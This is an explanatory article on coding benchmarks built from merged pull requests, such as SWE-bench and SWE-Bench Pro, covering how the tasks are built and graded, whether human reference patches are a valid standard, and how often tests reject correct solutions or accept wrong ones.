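# Coding evaluations built from pull requests: is the human solution a valid standard, and what do pass/fail tests miss?

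## How does a merged pull request become a graded coding task?

Coding evaluations built from pull requests measure how well an AI model can repair or extend existing software. Researchers take a change that a programmer made to a real project, restore the project to its state before that change, and ask a model to do the same job. A script then grades the model's code by running the tests that came with the programmer's change. SWE-bench, which a group at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023, established this approach. AI companies now use tasks of this kind to compare models, and use far more of them for training.

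### Issues, pull requests and tests

A repository is a folder that holds a project's code and the history of every change to it. Each saved change is called a commit. Many open-source projects keep their repositories on GitHub, a hosting site where users can read the code and open numbered tickets called issues. GitHub recommends issues for bug reports, feature feedback, to-do items and questions about the code, so some give a programmer much more useful information than others.

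Someone with a fix normally opens a pull request instead of editing the shared code directly. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge changes from one branch (a parallel version of the code) into another. In code review, the project's maintainers, the people responsible for it, read the changes, comment on particular lines and often ask for revisions before they merge or reject the request. Reviewers can also use automated checks, which include test runs and builds of the proposed code, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*.

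A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the code on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good task. A user reported that SymPy's `kernS` function, which turns text into a formula, crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The pull request that fixed the crash also added a test, whose essential line is `assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`. That line crashes on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Programmers write such tests largely to keep old bugs from returning, and benchmark makers can use the same tests for grading.

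### From pull request to task

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept 11,407 candidates that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that edited at least one file with a word like "test" in its path, which meant the contributor had probably written a test for the fix. A script detected resolved issues from phrases like "fixes #24" in the title, description or commit messages.

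Benchmark builders next split the pull request into two patches. Edits to files whose paths contain a test-related word become the test patch. All other edits become the reference patch, the human solution, which much of the literature calls the gold patch. The problem statement is the text of the linked issue plus any comments posted before the contributor's first commit, because later comments might give the solution away. The builders reset the code to the base commit, the exact state on which the contributor built the change.

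Old code rarely runs on a new machine without help, so Jimenez and colleagues worked out by hand which Python version, libraries and installation command each release version of each project needed. To validate each candidate task, a script applied the test patch to the old code and ran the tests, then applied the reference patch, ran them again and compared the two logs. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are called fail-to-pass tests, and they are used to check whether the issue has been resolved. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they are used to check that existing behaviour still works. The researchers removed every candidate that would not install, had no fail-to-pass test, or had a first log containing the kind of error Python gives when a name does not exist. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests they had started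 with.

A model attempting a task gets the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests or the reference patch. Evaluators also have to hide the fix recorded in the repository's later history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the group runs the benchmark in a bare Linux container with no network access and deletes all history later than the original issue. Epoch also skips 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines.

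After the model finishes, the grading script takes a clean copy of the base commit, installs the project, applies the test patch, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If the model's patch still doesn't apply after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the model scores zero.

### The grading rule

Write $r_t(p)$ for the result of test $t$ on the code with patch $p$: 1 if the test passes, 0 if it fails or never runs. Let $\varnothing$ stand for no patch at all and $p^*$ for the reference patch. Validation then defines two sets of tests, fail-to-pass ($F$) and pass-to-pass ($P$):

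$$F=\{t : r_t(\varnothing)=0,\ r_t(p^*)=1\} \qquad P=\{t : r_t(\varnothing)=1,\ r_t(p^*)=1\}$$

The score of a patch is the product of the individual results:

$$S(p)=\prod_{t\,\in\, F\cup P} r_t(p)$$

A single zero makes the whole product zero. The headline figure for a model is the percentage of tasks on which $S=1$.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) gives the example of a patch that passes seven of ten fail-to-pass tests. Under the rule it scores 0, the same as a patch that does nothing, although one could just as well report the fraction, 0.7. In an appendix, Jimenez and colleagues sorted patches into six outcomes. These included "Breaking Resolved", for a patch that passes every fail-to-pass test but breaks something else, and "Regression", the worst outcome, for a patch that fixes nothing and breaks something. The leaderboard counts both as failures.

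The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A single test is therefore often the only evidence that a patch does what the issue asked for, while the others check only whether it broke something that already worked. Even that check is incomplete, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request modified, as Wang, Pradel and Liu point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). Any test that the reference patch broke or left failing is in neither set, so it doesn't affect the grade.

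### What validation checks

In this notation, validation confirms that $S(\varnothing)=0$ and $S(p^*)=1$. The reference patch scores 1 by construction, since $F$ and $P$ contain only tests that it passes. Validation does not compute $S$ for any other patch, but a model will submit a different patch unless it happens to reproduce the human code.

How much this matters depends on how the tests work. In a task from Django, a Python web framework, the code that checks usernames accepted names ending in a newline. The human fix, reproduced in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaced `$` with `\Z` at the end of two search patterns. Another programmer might leave the patterns alone and reject newlines in a separate line of code. A test that submits a username ending in a newline and expects a refusal would pass either solution. A test that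 compared the patterns character by character with the human's would get through validation just as easily, but it would fail the second solution.

*SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a similar real case. A reference patch introduced a function named `to_bool`, and the new tests imported it by that name. On the old code, the import failed and stopped the whole test run. With the reference patch, all 21 tests passed. The tests therefore qualified as fail-to-pass, but a model that wrote a correct function and named it `to_boolean` would score zero. Jimenez and colleagues discarded tasks whose first log contained missing-name errors to avoid this problem.

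Validation can also let through a grader that checks far too little. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write grading scripts and found that some never ran the project's code. These scripts used `grep`, a text-search tool, to look for the expected lines in the source files. Such a script satisfies both conditions, because it fails on the old code and succeeds on the new, but it would also accept a patch that contained the right-looking lines and a logical error. The team had to add a separate language model to detect and reject these scripts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, uses the same pipeline and acknowledges that the pipeline ensures "executability and basic discriminativeness" but does not guarantee that the tests match the instruction.

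### The main benchmarks

SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks come from 12 projects, with 850 from Django and only 11 from Flask. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, but the median human fix changes only about 15 lines, usually inside one function, so finding the place to edit is a large part of the job. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

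OpenAI suspected that some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark. In 2024 it had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a serious problem with the issue text or the tests. This eliminated 68.3% of the sample, leaving roughly 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take more than an hour, chose the rest at random, and published the resulting 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Even so, Brand and Denain showed in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that about 90% of the tasks are fixes an experienced engineer could finish within an hour, and that nearly half come from Django. Verified scores were standard in announcements of new models until February 2026, when OpenAI said it had stopped reporting them, citing flawed tests and solutions that had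 leaked into training data.

The data company Scale AI built *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) to be a harder benchmark. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public, in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Another 858 are kept private as a check on overfitting, and 276 come from code that Scale bought from startups. The average reference patch changes 107 lines across four files.

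Pro also builds its tasks differently from the original benchmark. It starts from pairs of consecutive commits, so a task does not need a tidy issue and pull request behind it. People rewrite the problem statement and add a list of requirements, derived partly from the tests. If the tests call a new function, they give the model its name. They remove tests that are irrelevant or too broad, and they run the reference solution several times to find and remove tests that pass only some of the time. These changes should reduce the number of unfair failures, but they also give the model far more detail than an ordinary issue does. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended Pro in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation after its audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

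### The same recipe as training material

Tasks built to evaluate models can also be used to train them, with $S$ as the reward. The closest copy of SWE-bench for this purpose is SWE-Gym, which has 2,438 tasks from pull requests in 11 other Python repositories (*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, 2024). Its size is limited because few pull requests come with a usable issue, usable tests and an installation that still works.

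Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, collected more than 8,100 tasks by loosening the requirements. They used commits with or without a pull request, had a model write the issue text from the code change and the failing tests, and generated tests where the commit had none, but they kept the fail-to-pass check. In a small comparison, models trained on 400 successful attempts at tasks with synthetic issues resolved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% for models trained on tasks with real issues. At least at that scale, training doesn't seem to need human-written issues.

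Chen and colleagues built SWE-Universe for volume, collecting 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtering them down to about a million. For each one, a model installs the project, writes a grading script, and runs the script on the code before and after the fix. If the script does not distinguish the two versions, the model starts again. These retries raised the success rate on a trial set from 82.6% to 94%. The final dataset has 807,693 environments from more than 52,000 repositories, about 350 times the size of SWE-bench. The team acknowledges that some task descriptions are ambiguous and that some tests do not match their descriptions.

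### Why the recipe spread

Much of the appeal is low cost, because GitHub already holds the problem, a working solution and the tests, all written by people the benchmark makers did not have to pay. Once a model can also handle the installation, the whole process is automatic and can keep producing tasks from new pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues counted this among the main advantages of their design, because anyone can collect issues that postdate a model's training, so the model cannot have seen the answers. *SWE-rebench* (2025) turned the idea into a pipeline that continuously supplies new tasks.

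The tasks are also far more realistic than earlier ones. HumanEval, until then the usual coding benchmark, consists of 164 short, self-contained, handwritten problems. A SWE-bench issue comes from a user who wanted something fixed, and a maintainer judged the fix good enough to merge. Brand and Denain cite the maintainer's approval and OpenAI's human review as their two reasons to trust the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

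The best argument for the recipe is that every laboratory that runs the tests on the same patch gets the same result, at least once the environment is stable, and no reviewer's taste affects it. The script also doesn't compare the model's code with the human's. Jimenez and colleagues stress that a model is free to find a solution that differs from the reference, so the same rule can score very different systems on equal terms. On this view, the human patch only proves that the task is solvable, and a model's patch is judged by whether it fixes the bug without breaking what already worked. That description is accurate for a task like the `kernS` one, where the test checks exactly the example in the issue and any sound fix will pass.

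The 2023 SWE-bench paper warns in its discussion section that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable code, since the models' solutions were often less comprehensive, less efficient or harder to read than the human ones.

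## Is the merged human patch a valid standard of correctness?

A test in a SWE-bench task counts as fail-to-pass only if the human fix passes it. If the programmer made a mistake, or picked one of several reasonable behaviours, other solutions may have to do the same to pass. Software engineers have studied the general form of this problem, called the oracle problem, since the late 1970s.

### The oracle problem

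Running a program on thousands of inputs is easy to automate, but deciding whether each output is right is much harder. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the program under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding such a procedure.

A sorting program's output is easy to check, since anyone can see whether a list is in order. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker described the opposite extreme, programs that people write because they don't know the answer, such as a simulation of the airflow over a new wing. Most software is in between. Its users and maintainers know roughly what it should do, but nobody has written all of it down.

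Testers who lack a full specification use what Barr and colleagues call derived oracles, which come from documentation, records of earlier runs, or another version of the same program. A SWE-bench task relies on two of these. The pass-to-pass tests use the old code as the standard, on the assumption that whatever worked before should still work, and the fail-to-pass tests use the code with the human fix. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI pointed out that contributors write the fail-to-pass tests to validate one specific change, so they can be too strict for other solutions.

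*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* names two ways an oracle can err: a "miss", when the tester believes a faulty program has passed, and a "false alarm", when the tester believes a sound program has failed. It recommends treating an oracle as a tool that helps the tester decide but is sometimes wrong.

### What the issue permits and what the tests accept

Let $b(p)$ stand for the behaviour of the code with patch $p$, meaning everything that a user or another program could observe. Let $A$ be the set of behaviours that the issue permits. Let $T$ be the set of behaviours that the tests accept, which in the notation of the grading rule is

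$$T=\{\,b(p) : S(p)=1\,\}$$

The reference patch supplies a single behaviour, $b^*=b(p^*)$. Validation guarantees that $b^*$ lies in $T$, but not that it lies in $A$ or that $T$ and $A$ share any other behaviour.

Suppose a user files an issue requesting a way to sort a list of files by size, without specifying the order, and the human fix puts the largest file first. If the test checks for that order, a patch that puts the smallest first will fail even though it resolves the issue. This is a false rejection, because the patch's behaviour is in $A$ but not in $T$.

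Suppose a model's patch compares the sizes as text, so that a 9-kilobyte file counts as larger than a 10-kilobyte one. If every file in the test has a two-digit size, the patch passes. Its behaviour is in $T$ but not in $A$, so passing it is a false acceptance.

The human may also have compared the sizes as text. In that case $b^*$ lies outside $A$, and since $b^*$ is always in $T$, at least one wrong behaviour passes. If the tests never exercise the mistake, correct patches pass as well. But if the human ran the faulty code and copied its output into the test as the expected answer, then $A\cap T$ is empty and no correct patch can pass.

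Barr and colleagues define two desirable properties of an oracle. It is sound if everything it accepts is correct ($T\subseteq A$), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct ($A\subseteq T$). Both definitions rely on a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, which they concede nobody can know except in trivial cases. They add that an oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

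In coding tasks, the first problem is that $A$ has no clear boundary. People write issues for maintainers who already know the project. The Qwen Team notes in *The Verification Horizon* that the real intent behind a change may depend on offline discussions, old project conventions or what the maintainers expect. One issue in the team's examples refers the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. An issue may therefore leave open whether some behaviours are acceptable. Barr and colleagues' survey allows for this by defining an oracle as a partial function, which need not return a verdict in every case, whereas the SWE-bench rule always returns 0 or 1.

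Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, give an example from Caddy, a web server. A user reported that the server would not start if the `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. The official tests check the order of the addresses. A model's tests for the same issue ignore the order but require an error when the setting is empty. The issue mentions neither requirement. Both sets of tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, but among other people's patches, each set accepts one that the other rejects.

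Tests can pass the validation check, by telling the old code from the reference patch, and still often disagree with the official tests about other patches. Lu and colleagues had 12 combinations of model and coding tool write tests for 619 tasks, and ran those tests on 82,579 patches. The best of the 12 by their main measure, GPT-5.6-sol, wrote tests that told the old code from the reference patch on 59.29% of tasks. Its tests also sorted every other patch the way the official tests did on only 9.21% of tasks. The study calls a patch correct if it passes the official tests, so it measures how far the two sets of tests agree and can't show which set is right.

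### Comparing model patches with the human fix

Testers who have no trusted standard sometimes write the program twice, independently, and compare the outputs. Barr and colleagues call the second version a pseudo-oracle. If the outputs differ, either one version is wrong or the specification permits both. Neither version has to be perfect for the comparison to be useful, because testers can investigate wherever the outputs differ.

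Wang and colleagues used human reference patches in this way. They took every passing patch that three coding agents (language models equipped to read, edit and run code) had submitted on SWE-bench Verified. The agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, had submitted 877 such patches in total, and the leaderboard counted all of them as correct.

The researchers first ran every test file in each repository, including those the benchmark leaves out, and counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. To remove unstable tests, they reran each suspicious one 20 times on the reference patch. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for trailing spaces. By this measure, 7.8% of the plausible patches were wrong. In one Django task, CodeStory rewrote the function that encodes session data in an older format. The patch passed the benchmark's tests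 but failed another of the project's tests, apparently because the existing decoder could not read the new output.

The researchers then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which two patches behave differently. It skips any model patch identical to the reference apart from comments. For the rest, it records which functions the project's tests call and follows the calls down to the code that either patch changed. It selects up to ten functions close to that code. It then gives a language model both patches, the surrounding code and examples of the calls, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff keeps a test only if it passes 20 times out of 20 with one patch and fails at least once in 20 runs with the other.

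| Agent | Plausible patches | Fail the full developer suite | Behave differently from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |
| All three | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 260 (29.6%) |

The developers' full test suite would have missed 82.7% of the 260 divergent patches. The true number is probably higher, since PatchDiff used GPT-4o mini, a small model even then, and examined at most ten functions per patch.

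A patch that differs from the human one can still be correct, however. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand, using the issue, the code, both patches and all the test results. In 36 cases, the model and the human had made the same change in different ways. In 21, the model had changed some behaviour that the human left alone, and in only 4 had it omitted a change that the human made. The remaining 16 pairs had no change in common.

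The researchers judged 22 of the 77 patches (28.6%) to be certainly wrong. Eleven of these fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and six fixed it only for some inputs. Three included an unnecessary edit that did damage, and two had coding errors, such as a reference to an exception type that the code never defined. Half of the 22 passed every test the developers had written. The researchers judged only 4 patches (5.2%) to be certainly correct and could not tell whether the other 51 (66.2%) were correct.

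To estimate the effect on the leaderboard, they assumed that the share of wrong patches in the sample held for all 260. They then added the 23 patches that had failed the full developer suite without being among the 260:

$$\frac{0.286\times 260+23}{877}\approx 11\%$$

On this estimate, about one plausible patch in nine is wrong. This makes scores 6.4 percentage points too high on average according to the body of the paper, or 6.2 according to the abstract. That difference is trivial compared with the sampling uncertainty. Wang and colleagues give a margin of error of ±9.39 points for the share of wrong patches, and applying the formula to that range puts the estimate between about 8% and 14%. One author also did most of the judging and consulted a second only on unclear cases.

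The 51 undecided patches matter more than the margin of error, because the 11% estimate in effect counts them all as correct. If they were all wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. Better sampling can't narrow the range between these figures, because the issues don't contain the information needed to judge these patches.

### A clear error and an open question

The first of two cases from the study concerns `Point2D`, the SymPy class for a point in the plane. SymPy does not allow imaginary coordinates in these points. The old code raised an error if `im(a)` counted as true for any numeric coordinate `a`.

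The function `im(a)` returns the imaginary part of `a`. For a real number this is 0, which Python treats as false, so the check raises no error. But in SymPy's `evaluate(False)` mode, which leaves expressions unsimplified, `im(a)` returns an unevaluated expression, and Python treats that as true whatever the number is. A user who created the valid point (1, 2) in this mode got an error about imaginary coordinates.

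The human fix replaced `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`, so SymPy raises the error only if it can determine that the imaginary part is not zero. CodeStory's patch put the whole check inside `if evaluate:`, so it no longer runs when evaluation is off. Both patches fix the reported crash and pass the benchmark's tests.

PatchDiff then generated a test that creates `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. The human patch correctly raises the error, but CodeStory's patch creates the forbidden point. Wang and colleagues classed CodeStory's patch as wrong, and that seems right, because the issue complained about a false alarm in the check and did not ask to remove the check. This verdict doesn't depend on trusting the human patch, since the old code already rejected imaginary coordinates. The human patch was needed only to find the input that exposed the problem.

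The second case comes from Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. "Pickling" is Python's way of saving an object so that a program can load it later. A user could not pickle certain figures because the data to be saved included the canvas, which draws the figure on the screen, and Python can't pickle a canvas. CodeStory's patch sets the canvas to `None` when the figure is saved and leaves it at `None` after loading, which Wang and colleagues describe as common practice for this kind of problem. The human patch looks up the canvas whenever the code needs it, so the canvas is not saved but is still accessible after loading.

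The issue asks only for the error to stop, and Wang and colleagues found nothing in the repository that settles whether the canvas should be available after loading. The model's patch is wrong if the human patch defines correct behaviour, but fine if the issue does. They put it among the 51 undecided cases. The model's patch passed because none of the tests checked the canvas after loading. A slightly more thorough contributor could have added one line to the tests that made it fail.

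### When the human patch is wrong

The human code worked in both of these cases, but it was wrong in a task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers added two operators, `IsOneOf` and `IsNotOneOf`, which check whether a value appears in a list. They mistakenly made `IsNotOneOf` behave the same way as `IsOneOf`, and wrote a test to match. The value 3 is not in the list [5, 3.14159, 4], so `IsNotOneOf` should return true, but the test requires false.

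The developers later corrected the operator, but SWE-bench Pro took its task from the original commit and still uses the original tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a February 2026 post describing an audit of 100 tasks carried out with Claude, reports that an agent that implements the requirements correctly will fail. For this task, $A\cap T$ is empty. The case also illustrates a general weakness of the recipe. Builders freeze a project at one moment in its history, so the maintainers' later corrections don't reach the benchmark unless someone adds them.

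The PatchDiff paper includes an example in which the human patch introduces a bug. In Python, `(1)` is just the number 1, and a tuple (a fixed list of values) with one element needs a comma: `(1,)`. SymPy had a function that wrote out one-element tuples without the comma. The human fix, listed as sympy-23262 in SWE-bench Verified, adds a comma before the closing bracket of every tuple. That is right for one element and harmless for several, but an empty tuple now comes out as `(,)`, which is a syntax error. The old code correctly wrote `()`. The patch by Learn-by-interact adds no comma to an empty tuple. Wang and colleagues present the two patches only as an example of different implementations, but from the code it is fairly clear that the model's patch is better on this input. A grader that treated the human patch's behaviour as correct would penalise the model's patch here.

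Tests can also inherit spelling mistakes from the human patch. The Qwen Team describes a task from a project called cgbeacon2, whose entire instruction is "Code to delete a dataset". The test checks the program's output message against a fixed string containing the original programmer's typo, which a model could not infer from the instruction. A model that deletes the dataset and spells the message correctly therefore fails.

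Human patches also contain changes unrelated to the issue, because people tidy up nearby code while they work. In 2 of the 77 model patches that Wang and colleagues inspected, the behaviour differed from the reference patch because the reference included an unrelated edit. The models had left that code alone, and the researchers judged their patches correct. The mismatch is far larger in a task from PlasmaPy, a Python library for plasma physics. The issue reports that the package won't import if an optional library is missing, but the tests check physics calculations, so fixing the import bug has no effect on whether a patch passes.

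None of these studies counts how many reference patches in SWE-bench are wrong, or how many the maintainers later reverted. The closest count is from the older HumanEval benchmark. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues wrote their own solution to every problem and compared it with the official one on many generated inputs. They found defects in 18 of the official solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

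One of the ten was a function that checks whether a date is valid. To catch impossible days in April, June, September and November, it uses the condition `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python groups `and` before `or`, so this condition rejects any day above 30 in any month. The official solution therefore rejected 31 December 1999. Brackets around the two day conditions would have fixed the mistake, but none of the official tests exposed it. HumanEval's solutions did not go through a project's code review and nobody relied on them daily, so one can't simply apply the 11% to merged patches. But they are only a few lines long, which makes them far easier to get right than a change to a codebase of several hundred thousand lines.

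Research on ordinary software maintenance is closer to pull requests. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied bug fixes in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. In a sample of fixes for bugs found after release, at least 14.8% to 24.4% were incorrect and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of operations that run at once, the figure was 39%. The programmers and reviewers of the incorrect fixes usually didn't know the code well enough. In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the programmer had never touched the files before.

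Other estimates are lower. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a software blog post, quotes the software researcher Capers Jones, who estimated that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and more than 20% do in very complex and badly structured programs. Jones counted only new defects, while Yin and colleagues also counted fixes that didn't work.

Operating systems are harder to repair than most Python libraries, and SWE-bench includes only fixes that came with a working test, so its reference patches are probably better than the fixes in Yin and colleagues' sample. But a contributor's own test will usually miss whatever the contributor did not think of. The error rate among reference patches is therefore unlikely to be zero, and several percent seems plausible. Most of those errors would have little effect on grading, because the tests would not cover them. Cases like Flipt, where a solution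 must reproduce the error to pass the test, are presumably much rarer.

### What the reference patch is good for

A merged patch is still better evidence of correctness than most benchmarks have. Someone who knew the project wrote or reviewed it, the project's own checks ran on it, and in a library as popular as Django, many people then used the result. Review does fail, as Yin and colleagues found, but a mistake in a busy project has a fair chance of being noticed, as the one in Flipt was. Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% of the tasks that passed human review for SWE-bench Verified contain errors, which would leave at least 90% without them.

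The disagreements that Wang and colleagues settled also favour the human patches. The model was wrong in 22 of the 26. Of the other four, two came from unrelated edits in the reference patch, and two from generated tests that used inputs for which the program has no defined behaviour. So when the two patches differ and the right answer can be determined, the human patch is usually correct. The sample leaves out cases where both patches made the same mistake, since a comparison can't detect those. It also leaves out identical patches, which made up 15 of a subset of 133 examined more closely.

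Comparing patches is useful even if one doesn't trust the reference. Liu, Xia and colleagues found the errors in HumanEval by comparing one fallible solution with another. The Qwen Team gives the reference patch to a model that judges the quality of training tasks, and tells the model that a senior engineer wrote the patch but that it "may not be perfect". When the model had the patch, its recall in judging whether the tests match the instruction rose from 78.7% to 87.2%, but its precision fell from 78.7% to 75.9%.

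All this supports using the human patch to show that the task has a solution and to find inputs on which a model's patch deserves a closer look. The human patch can't define which behaviours are correct, because the human often had to choose between several that the issue allows. Correctness is also separate from whether the human made the best choice available and whether maintainers would accept a model's alternative.

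Asking people to judge each patch, instead of relying on the tests, would have caught the error in `Point2D` but would probably leave many other cases undecided. Barr and colleagues regard human judgement as the last resort when no automatic oracle is adequate. Wang and colleagues judged patches this way, with far more time and information than a grader normally has, and still could not decide two cases in three. They recommend running all of a project's functional tests by default, which would remove the 7.8% with little extra effort. They don't think grading can resolve the undecided cases, so they call for benchmarks with better-specified issues and for coding tools that ask the user what is wanted when an issue leaves it open.

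## How often do the tests reject correct solutions?

A patch that fails the tests may be wrong, or it may be correct and the tests unfair. Running the tests again won't settle which, so someone has to read the issue, the patch and the tests and decide. Figures from people who have done this range from under 4% to nearly 60%, mostly because they counted different things and looked at different tasks.

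### Narrow tests and wide tests

OpenAI sorted most of the unfair tests it found in SWE-bench Verified into narrow tests, which enforce implementation details that the issue doesn't specify, and wide tests, which check functionality that the issue doesn't mention.

Its example of a narrow test is pylint-4551. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, comes with a program called Pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that Pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. For the code `def __init__(self, a: str = None)`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`. The contributor who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests load it by name:

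`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The issue does not mention `get_annotation`. As in the `to_bool` task, a correct patch fails on the import if it gives the function another name or puts the same logic elsewhere. Jimenez and colleagues' filter for missing names did not remove this task, and the human reviewers of Verified later kept it.

Other narrow tests require a specific value rather than a specific name. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a date field in Django that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The request in the issue was to stop the crash, but the tests require the code to return the exact text `0-0-0`, so they reject a patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates. In another Pylint task, the request in the issue was to follow a standard that puts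 the program's data in `~/.local/share/pylint`. The human contributor used the system's cache directory instead, and the tests accept only that, so a patch that uses the location named in the issue fails. None of the 30 highest-scoring submissions on the leaderboard solved this task.

OpenAI's example of a wide test is sympy-18199. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers $x$ that satisfy

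$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p,$$

which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. If $a$ is a multiple of $p$, then $x=0$ is a solution, but the function did not return it. The issue reports this and gives the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The pull request, however, closed three issues about the function at once, and its description lists support for composite (non-prime) values of $p$. The task text contains only the issue about the missing zero, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

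In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) read all 500 tasks in Verified and the related GitHub discussions. They found 12 tasks in which the pull request resolved several issues but the task describes only one.

A test can also be both narrow and wide. In a task from the original SWE-bench, a user noticed that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored its `copy` setting, and asked whether they had missed something. The tests OpenAI reproduces require the function to warn that the setting is deprecated, which the issue does not request, and to use exact wording. The contributors had agreed on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot see.

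OpenAI now calls narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second name makes sense for the SymPy task, since its tests would be fair if the prompt included all three issues.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these 138 tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or human.

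| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% is the rate of faulty tasks in the subset OpenAI audited. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this was a selected hard subset, so the rate can't be applied to the rest of the benchmark. The audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%.

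The true share could be higher, because this audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. o3 can reliably pass unfair tests if it happens to make the same choices as the human or has memorized them. Still, unfair tests should be much rarer among tasks that models usually solve. Wang, Xu and He found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 41.2% of the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard systems had solved, but in only 5.7% of those that more than 100 systems had solved. Their overall figure, 13.6%, includes buggy or incomplete pull requests, which do not always cause a correct patch to fail.

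Epoch AI's lower estimate of 5–10% comes from Brand and Denain, who inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions could solve and found 14 of them invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved raised it to 10%. They meant the 10% as an upper bound and judged tasks strictly, counting one as invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours and the tests also covered negative minutes. Many programmers would expect a competent fix to handle both, so the estimates differ partly over how much a good engineer should infer from an issue. OpenAI's count of 82 tasks (16%) is well above the 50 implied by Brand and Denain's upper bound, but its review was much more thorough, so 16% is the better estimate.

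Aggarwal and Hu's estimate is higher still, at 23%, but they used a different standard. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue and its tests and judge whether every reasonable fix by competent developers who had seen only the issue would pass. A task was flagged only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks where Aggarwal and Hu already had clear evidence of whether the tests were fair, this method caught 89% of the unfair tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 tasks across Verified. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, against 88% of the others, so flagged tasks are much harder than usual but often still possible.

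To check the flags, the researchers then had Claude loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions, all of which had failed fail-to-pass tests without breaking any pass-to-pass test. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some of that increase is expected, because a weaker test lets more patches through even if the original was fair. When the researchers forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them, the patches the researchers inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

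Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the 61% as an upper bound on the share of correct patches among those they reran. On that basis, the top leaderboard submission's score would rise from 396 solved tasks to at most 437, so flagged tests would account for up to 41 of its 104 failures.

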